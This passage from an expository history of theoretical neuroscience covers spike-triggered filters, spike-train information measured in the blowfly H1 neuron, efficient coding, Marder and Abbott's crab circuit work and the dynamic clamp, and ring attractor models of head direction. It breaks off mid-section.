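The model is popular because reverse correlation recovers the filter even though the neuron is nonlinear. Suppose a neuron responds only to the latest of two light values. The stimuli (1, 2) and (1, −2), with the latest value first, then produce the same firing rate, and in Gaussian noise they are equally likely. Their average is (1, 0), so the older value, which doesn't affect the firing rate, cancels out. The same pairing works for any filter, because every stimulus has an equally likely mirror image on the other side of the filter's direction, and the average of the two lies along the filter. Once the experimenter has w, they can find the curve N by grouping moments with similar g and averaging the spike counts in each group.

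Chichilnisky tested the model on ganglion cells from macaque retinas, with noise that had not been used to fit it. For one cell, the model predicted the spike count on a new trial with an error of 0.384 spikes per 15-millisecond bin. Averaging nine earlier trials with the same stimulus gave an error of 0.382. For a second cell, the model was about as accurate as the average of ten repeats, and averaging more repeats gave better predictions than the model. These results are impressive for a model with one filter and one curve, and Abbott counts such models among the best descriptions of what neurons do.

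The model is also wrong at fine time scales, because its Poisson step ignores the fact that real neurons cannot fire again immediately after a spike. Neurons also adapt to the brightness and contrast of a scene, whereas w and N are fixed. A neuron that responds equally to brightening and darkening has a spike-triggered average of zero, because each stimulus cancels against its negative, so the method finds no filter even though the cell may be responding strongly. Many cells in the visual cortex respond in nearly this way. Theorists corrected some of these faults, for instance by letting each spike influence later ones, or by measuring the variance of the stimuli before a spike as well as their average.

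A model that Chichilnisky's method fits well to a cell's responses to flickering noise may still predict its responses to natural images poorly, because the model may describe the cell only in the state that such noise puts it in. McIntosh, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017) found that networks with several layers of filters predicted retinal responses to natural scenes almost as well as the cells' own variability allows, and much better than linear-nonlinear models did.

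### Entropy and information

A filter describes what a neuron responds to but not how much an observer could learn from its spikes. For that, neuroscientists borrowed the measure that Claude Shannon devised in 1948 for telephone and telegraph lines. The entropy of a response R is

H(R) = −Σ p(r) log₂ p(r)

where p(r) is the probability of each possible response r. Entropy is the uncertainty about the response in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Some of a neuron's variability has nothing to do with the stimulus S, so one subtracts the entropy that remains when the stimulus is held fixed, H(R|S). The difference is the mutual information:

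I(R;S) = H(R) − H(R|S)

Suppose two stimuli are equally common, and a neuron fires on 90% of presentations of one and 10% of presentations of the other. It fires half the time overall, so H(R) is 1 bit. About 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the response remain once the stimulus is known. Each response therefore provides about 0.53 bits of information about the stimulus on average, although an observer could use it to guess the stimulus correctly 90% of the time.

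The same formula puts a ceiling on what a spike train can carry. Take a neuron that fires 40 spikes per second, and divide time into bins of 2 milliseconds, each of which holds one spike or none. The chance of a spike in a bin is 40 × 0.002 = 0.08. The entropy of one bin is then

−0.08 log₂ 0.08 − 0.92 log₂ 0.92 ≈ 0.29 + 0.11 = 0.40 bits

With 2-millisecond bins, a spike train can carry at most about 201 bits per second, or 5 bits per spike. Dependence between bins and noise both lower this limit. Narrower bins raise it, to 242 bits per second at 1 millisecond, because they record the time of each spike more exactly. This made it possible to test by measurement the old argument over whether exact spike timing matters. If exact timing is just noise, finer bins should add entropy but no information.

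### Reading motion from one fly neuron

The best-known measurements came from H1, a blowfly neuron that responds to horizontal motion across the whole visual field and helps steer flight. In *Statistical Reliability of a Blowfly Movement-Sensitive Neuron*, Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck and William Bialek recorded from both H1 and the photoreceptors that supply it, so they could compare the neuron's reliability with the quality of its input. De Ruyter van Steveninck was the experimentalist, and Bialek had trained as a theoretical physicist.

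With Fred Rieke and David Warland, they then tried to recover an unknown stimulus from the spikes, reversing the usual practice of predicting spikes from a known stimulus. Bialek, Rieke and colleagues presented the work, *Reading a Neural Code*, at a conference in 1989 and published it in *Science* in 1991. They had reason to doubt that firing rates were the right description. A chasing fly can correct its course within 30 milliseconds, and H1 fires at most 100 to 200 times a second, so the fly must act on a few spikes. It also has only a handful of such neurons, so it cannot average over many of them.

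The fly watched a random pattern that jumped sideways every half a millisecond, which made its velocity close to white noise. The team estimated that velocity by replacing each spike with a fixed waveform F and adding up the copies:

s_est(t) = Σᵢ F(t − tᵢ)

The spikes occur at times tᵢ, and F is the waveform that minimizes the squared difference between the estimated and true velocity. Finding F is a standard problem in signal processing, but the method worked surprisingly well. Adding a term for pairs of spikes made a negligible difference. An observer could use one second of spikes to judge a slow back-and-forth movement to within 0.01 degrees, although the fly's photoreceptors are 1.35 degrees apart. For fast movements, the error approached the minimum that photoreceptor noise allows at any later stage.

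The estimate has to lag behind the stimulus because a spike reflects motion that has already happened. The estimate was useless at a lag of 10 milliseconds and stopped improving beyond about 40 milliseconds, which is close to the fly's own reaction time. H1 signals motion well in only one direction, and the fly combines signals from both eyes, so the team recorded from one cell and imitated the other by also playing the motion in reverse.

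Any such reconstruction gives only a lower limit on the information, since a better decoder might extract more. Strong, Koberle and colleagues, in *Entropy and Information in Neural Spike Trains* (1998), measured the information without a decoder. They cut the spike train of H1 into bins of 3 milliseconds and treated each run of ten bins as a word of ones and zeros. They calculated the total entropy from the frequencies of the words in a long recording. They then showed the fly the same motion repeatedly, tallied the words at each moment of the motion across repeats, and counted the remaining variation as noise.

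A short recording misses rare words, which makes the estimated entropy too low. There are roughly 200,000 likely words of 100 milliseconds, and seeing each of them even once would take more than three hours. Strong and colleagues therefore used shorter words, checked how the estimate changed as they included more of their data, and extrapolated to an infinitely long recording and infinitely long words. As an independent check, they counted how often two words picked at random were identical. If N words are equally common, one in N pairs will match on average. In general, the frequency of matches gives a lower bound on the entropy that is less sensitive to missing words.

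The total entropy was 157 ± 3 bits per second, close to the maximum of about 178 for 40 spikes per second at this resolution. The information was 78 ± 5 bits per second, or 1.8 bits per spike. As the team shortened the bins from 800 milliseconds to 2, the entropy rose about fortyfold and the information rose almost in proportion, reaching 90 bits per second. The information was about half of the entropy at every bin size, so the fine timing of this neuron's spikes was not just noise.

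It is less certain how far this extends beyond H1. Strong and colleagues found a similar figure, about 2 bits per spike, in three minutes of recordings from a monkey's visual cortex. The H1 result also depends on the stimulus, which was a pattern of stripes shown to an immobilized fly. In *Neural Coding of Natural Stimuli*, Nemenman, Lewen and colleagues (2008) used motion closer to what a fly meets in flight and found information in spike times at a resolution finer than a millisecond. But a neuron that follows a fast stimulus will have precisely timed spikes anyway, so precise timing doesn't necessarily mean that the pattern of spikes is a special code. A rate in bits also can't be used to determine what the information is about, or whether the fly uses it.

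### Efficient coding

In 1961 the physiologist Horace Barlow suggested that early sensory neurons respond as they do because they strip out redundancy. Natural images are repetitive, since neighbouring points tend to be equally bright, and the human optic nerve has about a million fibres, far fewer than the eye has photoreceptors. In its later form, efficient coding is the hypothesis that sensory neurons are adapted to carry as much information as possible about natural stimuli within their limits. Abbott words it slightly differently, as conveying the information faithfully with as little activity as possible. Theorists thus have some freedom to choose what the neuron maximizes and which costs it faces, which makes the hypothesis easier to fit to known facts.

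Simon Laughlin found a case with very little freedom. Suppose a cell has a fixed range of output and the same noise at every level. It carries the most information if it uses all its levels equally often. If a cell has four distinguishable levels and natural contrasts fall into them in the proportions 10, 40, 40 and 10%, the entropy is 1.72 bits. With 25% in each, it is 2 bits. The best response curve therefore rises steeply where contrasts are common and is flat where they are rare:

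response(c) = maximum response × (share of natural contrasts below c)

In 1981 Laughlin measured the contrasts in natural scenes, computed this curve from them and compared it with the responses of cells just behind the photoreceptors in the blowfly's eye. The two agreed closely. This was about as near as the early work on efficient coding came to a real prediction. Laughlin published the curve and the recordings together, so he did not forecast an unknown result, but he computed the curve from the scenes alone, without adjusting it to fit the cells.

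The physicists Joseph Atick and Norman Redlich worked out in 1990 what the hypothesis implies for the retina. In natural images, doubling the number of stripes per degree in a pattern roughly halves its strength. A filter that boosts patterns in proportion to their fineness evens out these strengths and removes the similarity between neighbouring points. But the filter has to weaken very fine patterns, because their signal is weaker than the noise. Light in a small central spot excites the resulting cell, and light in the surrounding ring inhibits it. In dim light the noise matters more, and the inhibition from the ring fades.

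The theory explained results that researchers already had. Physiologists had recorded such cells in 1953, and a few years later they had seen the surround weaken in the dark. Explaining both facts with one principle gave the theory some support, but a theorist who knew the answer could choose the assumptions about noise to fit it. Extending the idea to time allowed a sharper test. Dawei Dong and Atick calculated in 1995 that cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between eye and cortex, should remove the slow, predictable part of natural scenes. The following year Yang Dan, Atick and Clay Reid showed films to cats and found that the cells' responses had lost most of their correlation over time, so their spectrum was nearly flat. White noise, which has no such correlation to remove, did not produce the same flat spectrum.

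The best-known result concerns the next stage, the primary visual cortex. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field wrote each small patch of a natural image as a sum of basic patterns φᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and had a computer search for the patterns that minimize

E = Σ [image − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ]² + λ Σᵢ C(aᵢ)

The first term is the error in reproducing the image. C is a penalty on activity that favours sparse solutions, in which most strengths are near zero, and λ sets its weight. The search started from random patterns and ended with short, oriented stripes at various positions and scales. These resemble the stimuli that best drive simple cells, which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had described in 1959.

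This result also came after the finding it explains, in this case by 37 years. But the computer was given only photographs, and the formula contains no reference to stripes or edges. The agreement is therefore much more informative than a curve with adjustable parameters fitted to recordings, though it doesn't show whether the cortex arrives at these patterns in the same way.

Fairhall, Lewen and colleagues, in *Multiple timescales of adaptation in a neural code*, returned to the fly to test the hypothesis. If a cell matches its response curve to the stimuli it meets, the curve should change when those stimuli change. They varied the statistics of the motion the fly saw and found that its visual system adjusted to keep the information high. The adjustment took about as long as an ideal observer would need to detect a change in the motion's variability.

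### Who reads the code?

Throughout this work, researchers describe neurons as "encoding" a stimulus. Romain Brette thinks the word has misled the field. *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (Brette, 2018) drew 25 published replies, which he answered in *Neural coding* (Brette, 2019). He argues that an experimenter chooses the stimulus and records how the spikes depend on it, but the animal has only the spikes. To read them as a code, it would already need to know what they stand for, and a theory of perception has to explain that knowledge. He points out that heart cells also fire faster when an animal runs, yet nobody says that they encode running speed for the brain.

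Brette also objects that talk of coding suggests a causal chain in which each stage produces a message and passes it to the next, whereas neurons, body and surroundings act on one another continuously. He compares this to three gears that all touch each other. Any two would turn together, but all three lock, and studying the gears in pairs would not reveal why.

His best evidence that the metaphor harms research comes from studies of hearing. For decades, researchers believed that the firing rates of certain brainstem neurons encode the difference in loudness between the two ears, as the accepted model of sound localization required. A 2018 study showed that they had mostly recorded from the wrong cells and missed the neurons that project to other areas, which fire only briefly.

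Some of the replies defended coding outright. C. R. Gallistel argued that an insect navigating by the sun must subtract one angle from another, so its brain must hold both angles. Brette replies that the insect's behaviour shows only that it acts as if it did the subtraction. David Barack and Andrew Jaegle pointed out that a loop can consist of simple one-way links, an objection that Brette's example of the gears answers. Justin Garson argued that Adrian could hardly have asked how spikes relate to a stimulus without thinking of a code. Garson's argument is the weakest of the three because, as Brette says, people study how air pressure relates to rain without supposing that one encodes the other. Other commentators thought Brette had not gone far enough. Santoro, Hill and colleagues (2019) added, in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?*, that the metaphor is also an insufficient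 guide for building learning machines.

The fly experiments are a test of the argument, because Bialek and colleagues said explicitly that they were taking the organism's point of view. They did so in one respect, since their decoder works from a single stretch of spikes, without averaging. But they found the waveform F by comparing the estimate with the true motion, which the fly cannot do. Evolution may have fitted the fly's downstream circuits in a similar way, though recordings from H1 alone cannot show this. The finding on adaptation has the same problem. When a neuron changes its response curve, its spikes convey more information only if the circuits that receive them adjust for the change, and Brette asks for evidence that the rest of the brain does this.

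Brette's criticism therefore applies to the inference from "an experimenter can decode this" to "the brain represents this", and much less to the measurements. He accepts that the optic nerve poses a real communication problem and that Barlow's and Laughlin's questions about it were legitimate. In his 2026 book, which he summarizes on his web page *The brain, in theory*, he extends the criticism to computation, information and prediction, and proposes treating the brain as a developing community of living cells. Most theorists have kept the old vocabulary, some very loosely. Sompolinsky, in *Deciphering the mysteries of the neural code*, uses "neural code" for any mapping between brain activity and either thought or behaviour.

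### Why this work stayed close to recordings

Many physicists solved the Hopfield model without using any recordings, but computing a spike-triggered average requires recorded spikes. Theorists who wanted to measure filters or information therefore had to work with an experimentalist or become one, which is why Marmarelis worked with Naka and Bialek worked with de Ruyter van Steveninck. They also had to design the experiment for the analysis from the start, with noise as the stimulus and enough identical repeats to estimate variability.

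The test was also quick. After fitting a model, Chichilnisky could play 20 seconds of new noise 25 times and see at once how far off the predictions were. Attractor models were harder to test because an attractor is a property of a whole network, and in the 1980s experimenters usually recorded one neuron at a time and could not measure the weights between neurons. Sompolinsky dates direct evidence for ring-shaped attractors to recent years, long after he and others had proposed them. Much of the difference came from the choice of problem rather than from better habits. The sensory theorists worked near the eye and ear, where experimenters can control a neuron's input. When they turned from measurement to general principles, as Atick, Redlich, Olshausen and Field did, they too relied mainly on results that others had published years before.

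A filter stays close to the data but, like a tuning curve, only describes how the response depends on the stimulus. Many different circuits could produce the same w, so Marmarelis's other question, how the system computes its output, remained open.

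## How mathematicians and physicists modelled small circuits alongside experimentalists

Filters fitted to a neuron's spikes do not model the membrane that produces the spikes. Mathematicians mostly started from the membrane, because Hodgkin and Huxley had already described it with differential equations, which mathematicians knew how to analyse. They worked on single cells and on circuits small enough for experimenters to identify every neuron. Some physicists later joined them.

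### What the Hodgkin–Huxley equations compute

Ions cross the membrane through channels, and each kind of channel pulls the voltage towards its own reversal potential E, where the current through it stops. In the squid axon this is about +50 millivolts for sodium and −77 for potassium. The current through a set of channels is their conductance multiplied by the distance of V from E, so the voltage follows

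C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

C is the membrane's capacitance, I is current from an electrode, and the last term is a constant leak. The sodium conductance would be g_Na if every channel were open, and m³h is the fraction that is open. The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1, and each moves towards a value that depends on the voltage. For n,

dn/dt = (n∞(V) − n) / τₙ(V)

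Hodgkin and Huxley measured n∞ and τₙ, and the matching curves for m and h, by holding the voltage at one level after another and recording the current. Unlike the integrate-and-fire model, their equations contain no rule for producing a spike, but a spike appeared when they let the voltage vary freely. A small rise in voltage quickly raises m, so sodium enters and raises the voltage further. Then h falls, which shuts off the sodium, and n rises, which lets potassium out and drives the voltage below rest. The calculated spike travelled at 18.8 metres per second, compared with 21.2 in the real axon.

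Theorists call these models conductance-based, and can add as many currents as they need to describe a cell. But when a model has four or more variables, it is hard to see why it behaves as it does.

### Why a neuron fires, rests or bursts

In 1961 Richard FitzHugh, a biophysicist at the US National Institutes of Health, noticed that the four variables fall into two pairs. V and m change fast and together, while h and n change slowly and almost in step. He replaced each pair with one variable, and Jin-ichi Nagumo built an electronic circuit that obeyed the same equations the next year:

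dv/dt = v − v³/3 − w + I

dw/dt = ε (v + a − b w)

Here v stands for the voltage and w for the slow recovery that ends a spike. With two variables, every state of the neuron is a point on a plane, called the phase plane. The points where v stops changing form a curve that falls to a valley at v = −1, rises to a hump at v = +1 and then falls again. The points where w stops changing form a straight line. The neuron can rest where the line crosses the curve.

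With the common values a = 0.7, b = 0.8 and ε = 0.08 and no input, the line and the curve cross at v = −1.2, just left of the curve's valley. After a small push, the point returns to the crossing. A larger push carries it past the middle of the curve, and v rises quickly until the point reaches the right-hand side. Then w slowly climbs until the point passes the hump and v falls back, completing a spike. A second spike is hard to trigger while w recovers.

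Steady input raises the curve and moves the crossing to the right. Above I = 0.33 the crossing is unstable, so the point keeps circling and the neuron fires repeatedly. Above 1.42 the crossing is stable again, but at a high voltage, and the neuron stops firing. Real neurons also stop firing when experimenters stimulate them too strongly. Because w in the reduced model matches no single channel, the model cannot predict what a drug that blocks one channel will do.

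A burst is a group of spikes followed by a pause, and explaining it requires a third, much slower variable. In the mid-1980s John Rinzel, a mathematician also at the National Institutes of Health, held the slow variable fixed and studied how the fast ones behaved at each of its values. Over some range of those values, both rest and repetitive firing are stable. If the slow variable is calcium inside the cell, firing raises the calcium level until the cell can no longer keep firing, and during the pause the level falls until the cell can no longer stay at rest. In 1999 Robert Butera, Rinzel and the experimentalist Jeffrey Smith applied this approach to the brainstem cells that help set the rhythm of breathing. They proposed that these cells burst because of a sodium current that shuts off slowly. Smith and others then measured such a current in the cells, though researchers still dispute whether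 the breathing rhythm depends on it.

As input increases, some neurons start firing at a very low rate, whereas others jump straight to a fairly high one. In 1996, Bard Ermentrout showed that a brief excitatory push almost always brings forward the next spike in the first kind of neuron, but can delay it in the second kind if the push comes early in the cycle. Experimenters can measure this shift in timing in a single cell and use it to predict whether two connected cells will fire together.

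Nancy Kopell and Ermentrout also explained how a lamprey, an eel-like fish, swims. A wave of contraction runs from head to tail, and each segment of the spinal cord lags the one in front by about 1% of a cycle at any swimming speed. Kopell and Ermentrout found that identical segments produce a constant lag if the connections in one direction dominate, so the head segments don't have to run naturally faster than the rest. They predicted what would happen when an experimenter rhythmically bends one end of the cord. Thelma Williams and Karen Sigvardt did the experiment, and the result suggested that connections running towards the head set the lag, although the wave travels towards the tail.

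Eve Marder recalls in *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography* that when she met Kopell in the late 1980s, Kopell was looking to neuroscience for interesting mathematical problems. Marder writes that Kopell now uses mathematics to clarify problems in neuroscience.

### A particle physicist in a crab laboratory

Marder's laboratory at Brandeis University studies the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach of crabs and lobsters. One of its circuits produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order. The AB and PD cells set the pace and inhibit the LP and PY cells. These fire as they rebound from the inhibition, and LP fires before PY. The rhythm continues when the ganglion is kept in a dish, and experimenters know which cell connects to which.

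In the late 1980s the laboratory measured several currents in the LP cell and helped build a conductance-based model from them. Marder found the work frustrating because the currents the researchers could not measure accurately were critical, and nobody knew whether to use the best recording of each current or the mean. Changing one conductance in the model also meant adjusting others to compensate, although every real LP cell somehow arrived at a combination that worked.

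Larry Abbott, then a theoretical particle physicist at Brandeis, had begun working on artificial memory networks with his student Tom Kepler. Kepler met one of Marder's students at a lunch for fellowship donors, visited the laboratory and ran to fetch Abbott. Abbott, who was 39 and had taken one biology course, heard the spikes over a loudspeaker the experimenters had left on. He says in Symmetry's *A physicist in the neurobiology lab* that he knew at once he wanted to do neuroscience and was "terrified".

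Marder gave Abbott a standard textbook, and for months he came to her office almost daily with questions. She concluded that the main obstacle for a physicist is that the facts of neuroscience are "not derivable", so one has to learn a great many names and mechanisms before thinking creatively about them. Abbott spent about a year in transition, working with Marder every day. They published together for more than a decade and co-founded a fellowship centre at Brandeis. Abbott later founded a theory centre at Columbia University.

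After failing to tune a model neuron by hand, Marder wanted to know how a real neuron balances its conductances. She pressed Abbott for an explanation for most of a year, and he replied that the problem was too hard. He eventually proposed that the cell could use calcium to gauge its own activity and adjust all its channels by negative feedback, without measuring each conductance. They published the first such model with Gwendal LeMasson in 1993. Gina Turrigiano then found experimental support in cultured neurons from the ganglion, and in 1998 she and colleagues reported that rat neurons also scale the strength of their synapses to their activity.

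### The dynamic clamp

Marder and Abbott also wanted to wire cultured neurons into circuits of their own design. Marder first thought of letting the voltage of one cell control an electrode that released a transmitter onto another. Abbott saw that a simple electronic circuit could imitate a direct electrical connection instead. An early conversation with Rinzel helped turn this into a programmable method, which Sharp, O'Neil and colleagues (1993), in *Dynamic clamp*, described. Hugh Robinson and Nobufumi Kawai developed a similar method independently. The dynamic clamp adds a simulated channel to a living neuron in a fast loop:

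1. Measure the neuron's voltage V.
2. Compute the current that the simulated channel would pass into the cell at that voltage, I = g (E − V). If the conductance g depends on voltage or time, update it first.
3. Inject that current through an electrode.
4. Repeat, thousands of times per second.

If g is 10 nanosiemens and E is −75 millivolts, the computer draws out 0.25 nanoamperes when the cell is at −50 millivolts but only 0.05 when it is at −70. A constant current would be the same at both voltages, unlike the current through an open channel. In an early test, the inhibitory transmitter GABA lowered a crab neuron's voltage and weakened its response to test pulses, and a simulated GABA conductance had the same two effects.

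If g depends on the voltage of a second neuron, the simulated channel becomes a synapse, whose strength the experimenter can set. In *The dynamic clamp comes of age*, Prinz, Abbott and Marder describe two lobster neurons that fired in alternation once artificial synapses let them inhibit each other. The clamp can also subtract a conductance. Piercing a leech heart neuron with an electrode makes it leak, and the cell burst naturally only when the clamp cancelled the leak. In *Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons*, Renaud-LeMasson, Marder and colleagues connected simulated neurons to a living circuit in real time. In 2005 Theoden Netoff, John White, Kopell and others used the method to test the theory of spike timing. They measured how artificial synaptic inputs shifted the spikes of single cells from the hippocampal region, and from these shifts they could predict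 well how pairs of cells would fire once connected.

The first programs pushed computers to their limits, and O'Neil had to write the code in machine language. By 2004, laboratories around the world were using at least 20 versions. The simulated channels act only at the electrode's tip, whereas many real channels are on the dendrites. The electrode's current also brings in no calcium, so the clamp cannot reproduce any chemical effects of a real channel. Within those limits, an experimenter can test one term of a conductance-based model while the living cell supplies the rest.

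### More than 20 million versions of one circuit

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely the pyloric circuit has to set its synapses and channels. They reduced it to three model cells, one for the AB and PD pacemakers together, one for LP and one for all the PY cells, with seven inhibitory synapses between them. They had five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, each with eight membrane conductances. Four synapses could take five strengths, from 0 to 100 nanosiemens, and the three synapses onto PY could take six. The number of possible circuits is therefore

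5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000

Simulating all of them took a cluster of computers several months. In 20% of the circuits, the three cells burst in the right order. For a stricter test, the team measured 15 features of the rhythm in 99 lobsters, such as its period and the length of each burst. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2%, all 15 features lay within two standard deviations of the lobsters' mean.

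These circuits had little else in common. They included all 150 combinations of model cells. Six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from LP to PY, exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the successful circuits and is also weak in real animals. In one pair of circuits with nearly identical rhythms, every conductance the team compared differed at least threefold. Even among circuits that matched a chosen rhythm to within 10% on all 15 features, most synapses varied over their full range.

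Prinz and colleagues picked their 16 model cells from a database of almost 1.7 million because these already behaved like the real cells in isolation, so the 2.2% does not estimate how often a random circuit would work. A real circuit must also keep working when hormones and other chemicals change its cells, which would probably rule out some of the successful combinations. The model circuit also tolerates changes in its synapses better than changes in the cells' own conductances. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports this from an analysis of 100 different parameter sets that gave similar rhythms in a modified version of the model.

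### Why an average model can fail

Modellers usually measure one conductance in one group of animals and another in a second group, and build a model from the averages. Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, had already shown that this method can fail. They gave 2,000 model neurons random values for five conductances and found 164 that fired exactly one spike per burst. A model neuron with the average conductances of those 164 fired three spikes per burst.

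| Model neuron | Sodium conductance (mS/cm²) | Potassium conductance (mS/cm²) | Spikes per burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 400 | 20 | 1 |
| Example 2 | 50 | 20 | 1 |
| Example 3 | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Average of all 164 | 283 | 38 | 3 |

To fire a second spike, a neuron needs enough potassium conductance to reset its voltage after the first and enough sodium conductance to start the next. It therefore stops at one spike if either conductance is low. On a graph of one conductance against the other, the one-spike neurons form an L. Averaging neurons low in sodium conductance with neurons low in potassium conductance can give a point between the arms of the L, where neither conductance is low and a neuron would not stop at one spike.

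Using the spread of the data as well as the mean did not help much. Of 500 further models drawn from within one standard deviation of the average, only 28% fired a single spike. Averaging did work for neurons with two or more spikes per burst, but modellers cannot know in advance whether it will work without measuring both conductances in the same cell. Some of the hand-tuning that modellers had attributed to measurement error may have been correcting errors caused by averaging.

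### How much real animals differ

Marder says the 2004 simulations completely changed how her laboratory designed and analysed experiments. The laboratory began to treat differences between animals as biology instead of noise, and to measure as many quantities as possible in each animal. When Goaillard et al. (2009) did this in wild crabs, the rhythm's period ranged from 0.53 to 1.44 seconds across 69 animals, but each group of cells started and stopped firing at much the same point in the cycle. The components varied more. A current in the LP cell that a hormone-like peptide switches on differed almost sixfold between crabs, and earlier work had found two- to fourfold differences in other currents and in channel-gene activity. Tobin, Cruz-Bermúdez and colleagues (2009), in *Correlations in Ion Channel mRNA in Rhythmically Active Neurons*, found three- to ninefold ranges of channel-gene activity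 in neurons of the crab's heart.

The spread probably wasn't just measurement error, because levels of gene activity were similar in the two PD cells of a single crab but differed between crabs. Many quantities were also correlated, which random errors would not cause. Crabs with a strong synapse from PD to LP tended to have a weak one from AB to LP, so the combined strength of the two synapses varied less than the strength of either one.

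It is less clear whether the correlations keep the rhythm working. Goaillard et al. tested many pairs and had between 11 and 22 crabs for most of the correlations, so some may be due to chance. A separate search through models of the LP cell found many that behaved correctly without strong correlations between their parameters. In *How conductance distributions are shaped by activity-dependent regulation rules*, O'Leary, Williams and colleagues (2013) offer an explanation based on Abbott's feedback idea. In their models, correlations between channels appear when simple rules adjust each conductance to the cell's activity, but not when one only searches for combinations that work. The correlations may therefore result from how a cell reaches a working combination, rather than being necessary for it to work.

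Marder's group also warmed the circuits to see whether hidden differences matter. Modest warming changed the rhythm similarly in all the preparations. At temperatures near or above the highest that the animals normally experience in the sea, the rhythm broke down differently in each animal.

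## Continuous attractor models of direction and position

The theorists who took up the rat's sense of direction in the 1990s had to guess the circuit from recordings of single cells. They had no wiring diagram to start from, unlike modellers of the crab's stomach rhythm.

James Ranck reported the first head-direction cells in 1984, in an area next to the rat's hippocampus called the postsubiculum. Each cell fires fast only when the head points in one direction, wherever the rat is standing. Skaggs, Knierim and colleagues, in *A Model of the Neural Basis of the Rat's Sense of Direction*, reviewed what experimenters knew by 1995. The cells keep the same preferred direction as the rat moves around, which they would not do if they simply responded to a landmark. They stay tuned for some time in the dark, although their preferred directions gradually drift. When two cells are recorded at the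 same time, their preferred directions always shift by the same amount.

These facts suggested that all the cells share one memory of direction, which the rat updates by path integration, adding up its own movements. Direction can take any value, so storing it requires a continuous attractor, an unbroken family of stable activity patterns. Hopfield's network could not hold such a memory because its attractors are separate patterns.

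### A bump on a ring

Imagine N neurons on a circle, ordered by preferred direction θ. In the brain they may lie anywhere, and in the postsubiculum neighbouring cells have unrelated preferred directions. In the version of the model that Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, analysed, the input hᵢ to neuron i follows

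τ dhᵢ/dt = −hᵢ + (1/N) Σⱼ W(θᵢ − θⱼ) [hⱼ]₊ + c

This is close to the circuit equation used for firing rates earlier. The firing rate [h]₊ equals h if h is positive and zero otherwise, and c is a constant input to every neuron. The weight W between two neurons depends only on the angle between their preferred directions. The simplest choice is

W(θ) = −J₀ + J₁ cos θ

J₀ inhibits all neurons equally. J₁ adds excitation between neurons with similar preferred directions and more inhibition between neurons with opposite ones. With J₀ = 12 and J₁ = 16.5, two neurons excite each other if their preferred directions are less than about 43 degrees apart, and otherwise inhibit each other.

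Suppose that all the neurons are equally active, apart from a slight excess of size ε on one side of the ring. The cosine weights feed this excess back to the same side, and it changes as

τ dε/dt = −(1 − J₁/2) ε

The self-exciting group of neurons in the early example of short-term memory obeyed the same equation, with w in place of J₁/2. If J₁ is below 2, the excess dies away. Above 2 it grows into a peak, and the inhibition silences the opposite side of the ring. Silent neurons feed nothing back, so the total feedback falls as the active group narrows, and the growth stops when the feedback is exactly 1. If the active neurons extend an angle ψ (in radians) to either side of the peak, this happens when

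J₁ (ψ − ½ sin 2ψ) / 2π = 1

For J₁ = 16.5, ψ is 50 degrees, so the network settles into a bump of activity 100 degrees wide, about as wide as the tuning curves experimenters had measured in the postsubiculum. The input c affects the bump's height but not its width.

These equations do not determine where the peak is, because the weights depend only on differences between angles. If one bump is a solution, the same bump rotated by any angle is also a solution. Hopfield's energy landscape had many separate valleys, whereas this network's has a single circular valley with a level floor. The network restores the bump's shape if a disturbance distorts it, but a bump that is moved along the ring stays in its new place. The network can therefore store any direction, but it cannot correct an error in the direction it stores.

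### From visual cortex to head direction

Amari had analysed such bumps in 1977, and Hansel and Sompolinsky (1998), in *Modeling Feature Selectivity in Local Cortical Circuits*, credit him with pioneering the theory. He studied a continuous line of on-off neurons with short-range excitation and longer-range inhibition. Because each neuron is either on or off, the two edges of a bump describe it fully, and the input at each edge must equal the threshold.

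Ben-Yishai, Lev Bar-Or and Sompolinsky (1995), in *Theory of orientation tuning in visual cortex*, introduced the cosine weights, which let them solve the ring with pen and paper. They studied cells that respond to edges at a particular angle. The tuning width of these cells barely changes with the stimulus's contrast, which is hard to explain if the tuning comes only from how inputs from the eye line up. In the ring model, connections within the cortex set the width, and the stimulus determines only the bump's position.

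The model makes predictions that other explanations do not. If the stimulus suddenly turns by 60 degrees, the bump should slide through the angles in between, at 200 to 400 degrees per second for one choice of parameters. Without orientation-specific connections in the cortex, the old bump would instead shrink while a new one grew at the new angle. The model also predicts that the activity of two neurons that excite each other can slowly fluctuate in opposite directions. This happens when the stimulus lies between their preferred angles, because a bump that wanders towards one moves away from the other.

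The ring is probably the wrong model for the visual cortex. *The ring model*, a set of notes for a class in theoretical neuroscience, gives two reasons. First, the input to the cortex, after subtracting its constant part, already has tuning that does not depend on contrast. Second, changing how fine the stripes in a stimulus are changes the tuning of both the input and the cortical cells, so the cortex does not impose a fixed tuning width. The notes also call the ring a workhorse of theoretical neuroscience. The model suited head direction better, because head-direction cells stay active without a visual stimulus.

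### Moving the bump

A compass also has to turn when the animal does. Skaggs and colleagues, who were the first to use attractor dynamics in a model of head direction, added two further rings of "rotation" cells, one for right turns and one for left. During a right turn, the mechanism works as follows:

1. Vestibular cells, which carry signals from the balance organs of the inner ear, excite all the right-rotation cells.
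2. Each right-rotation cell also receives input from the head-direction cell at the same point on the ring. It needs both inputs to fire, so only the rotation cells at the bump become active.
3. These cells excite the head-direction cells just to the right of the bump, and the bump moves right.
4. The bump activates the next rotation cells, and the process continues until the head stops turning.

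In the equation, the offset connections add a lopsided term, v sin(θᵢ − θⱼ), to the weights, where v is proportional to how fast the head turns. The term raises the input on one flank of the bump and lowers it on the other. In a large cosine ring the bump then keeps its shape and travels at

speed = v / (J₁ τ)

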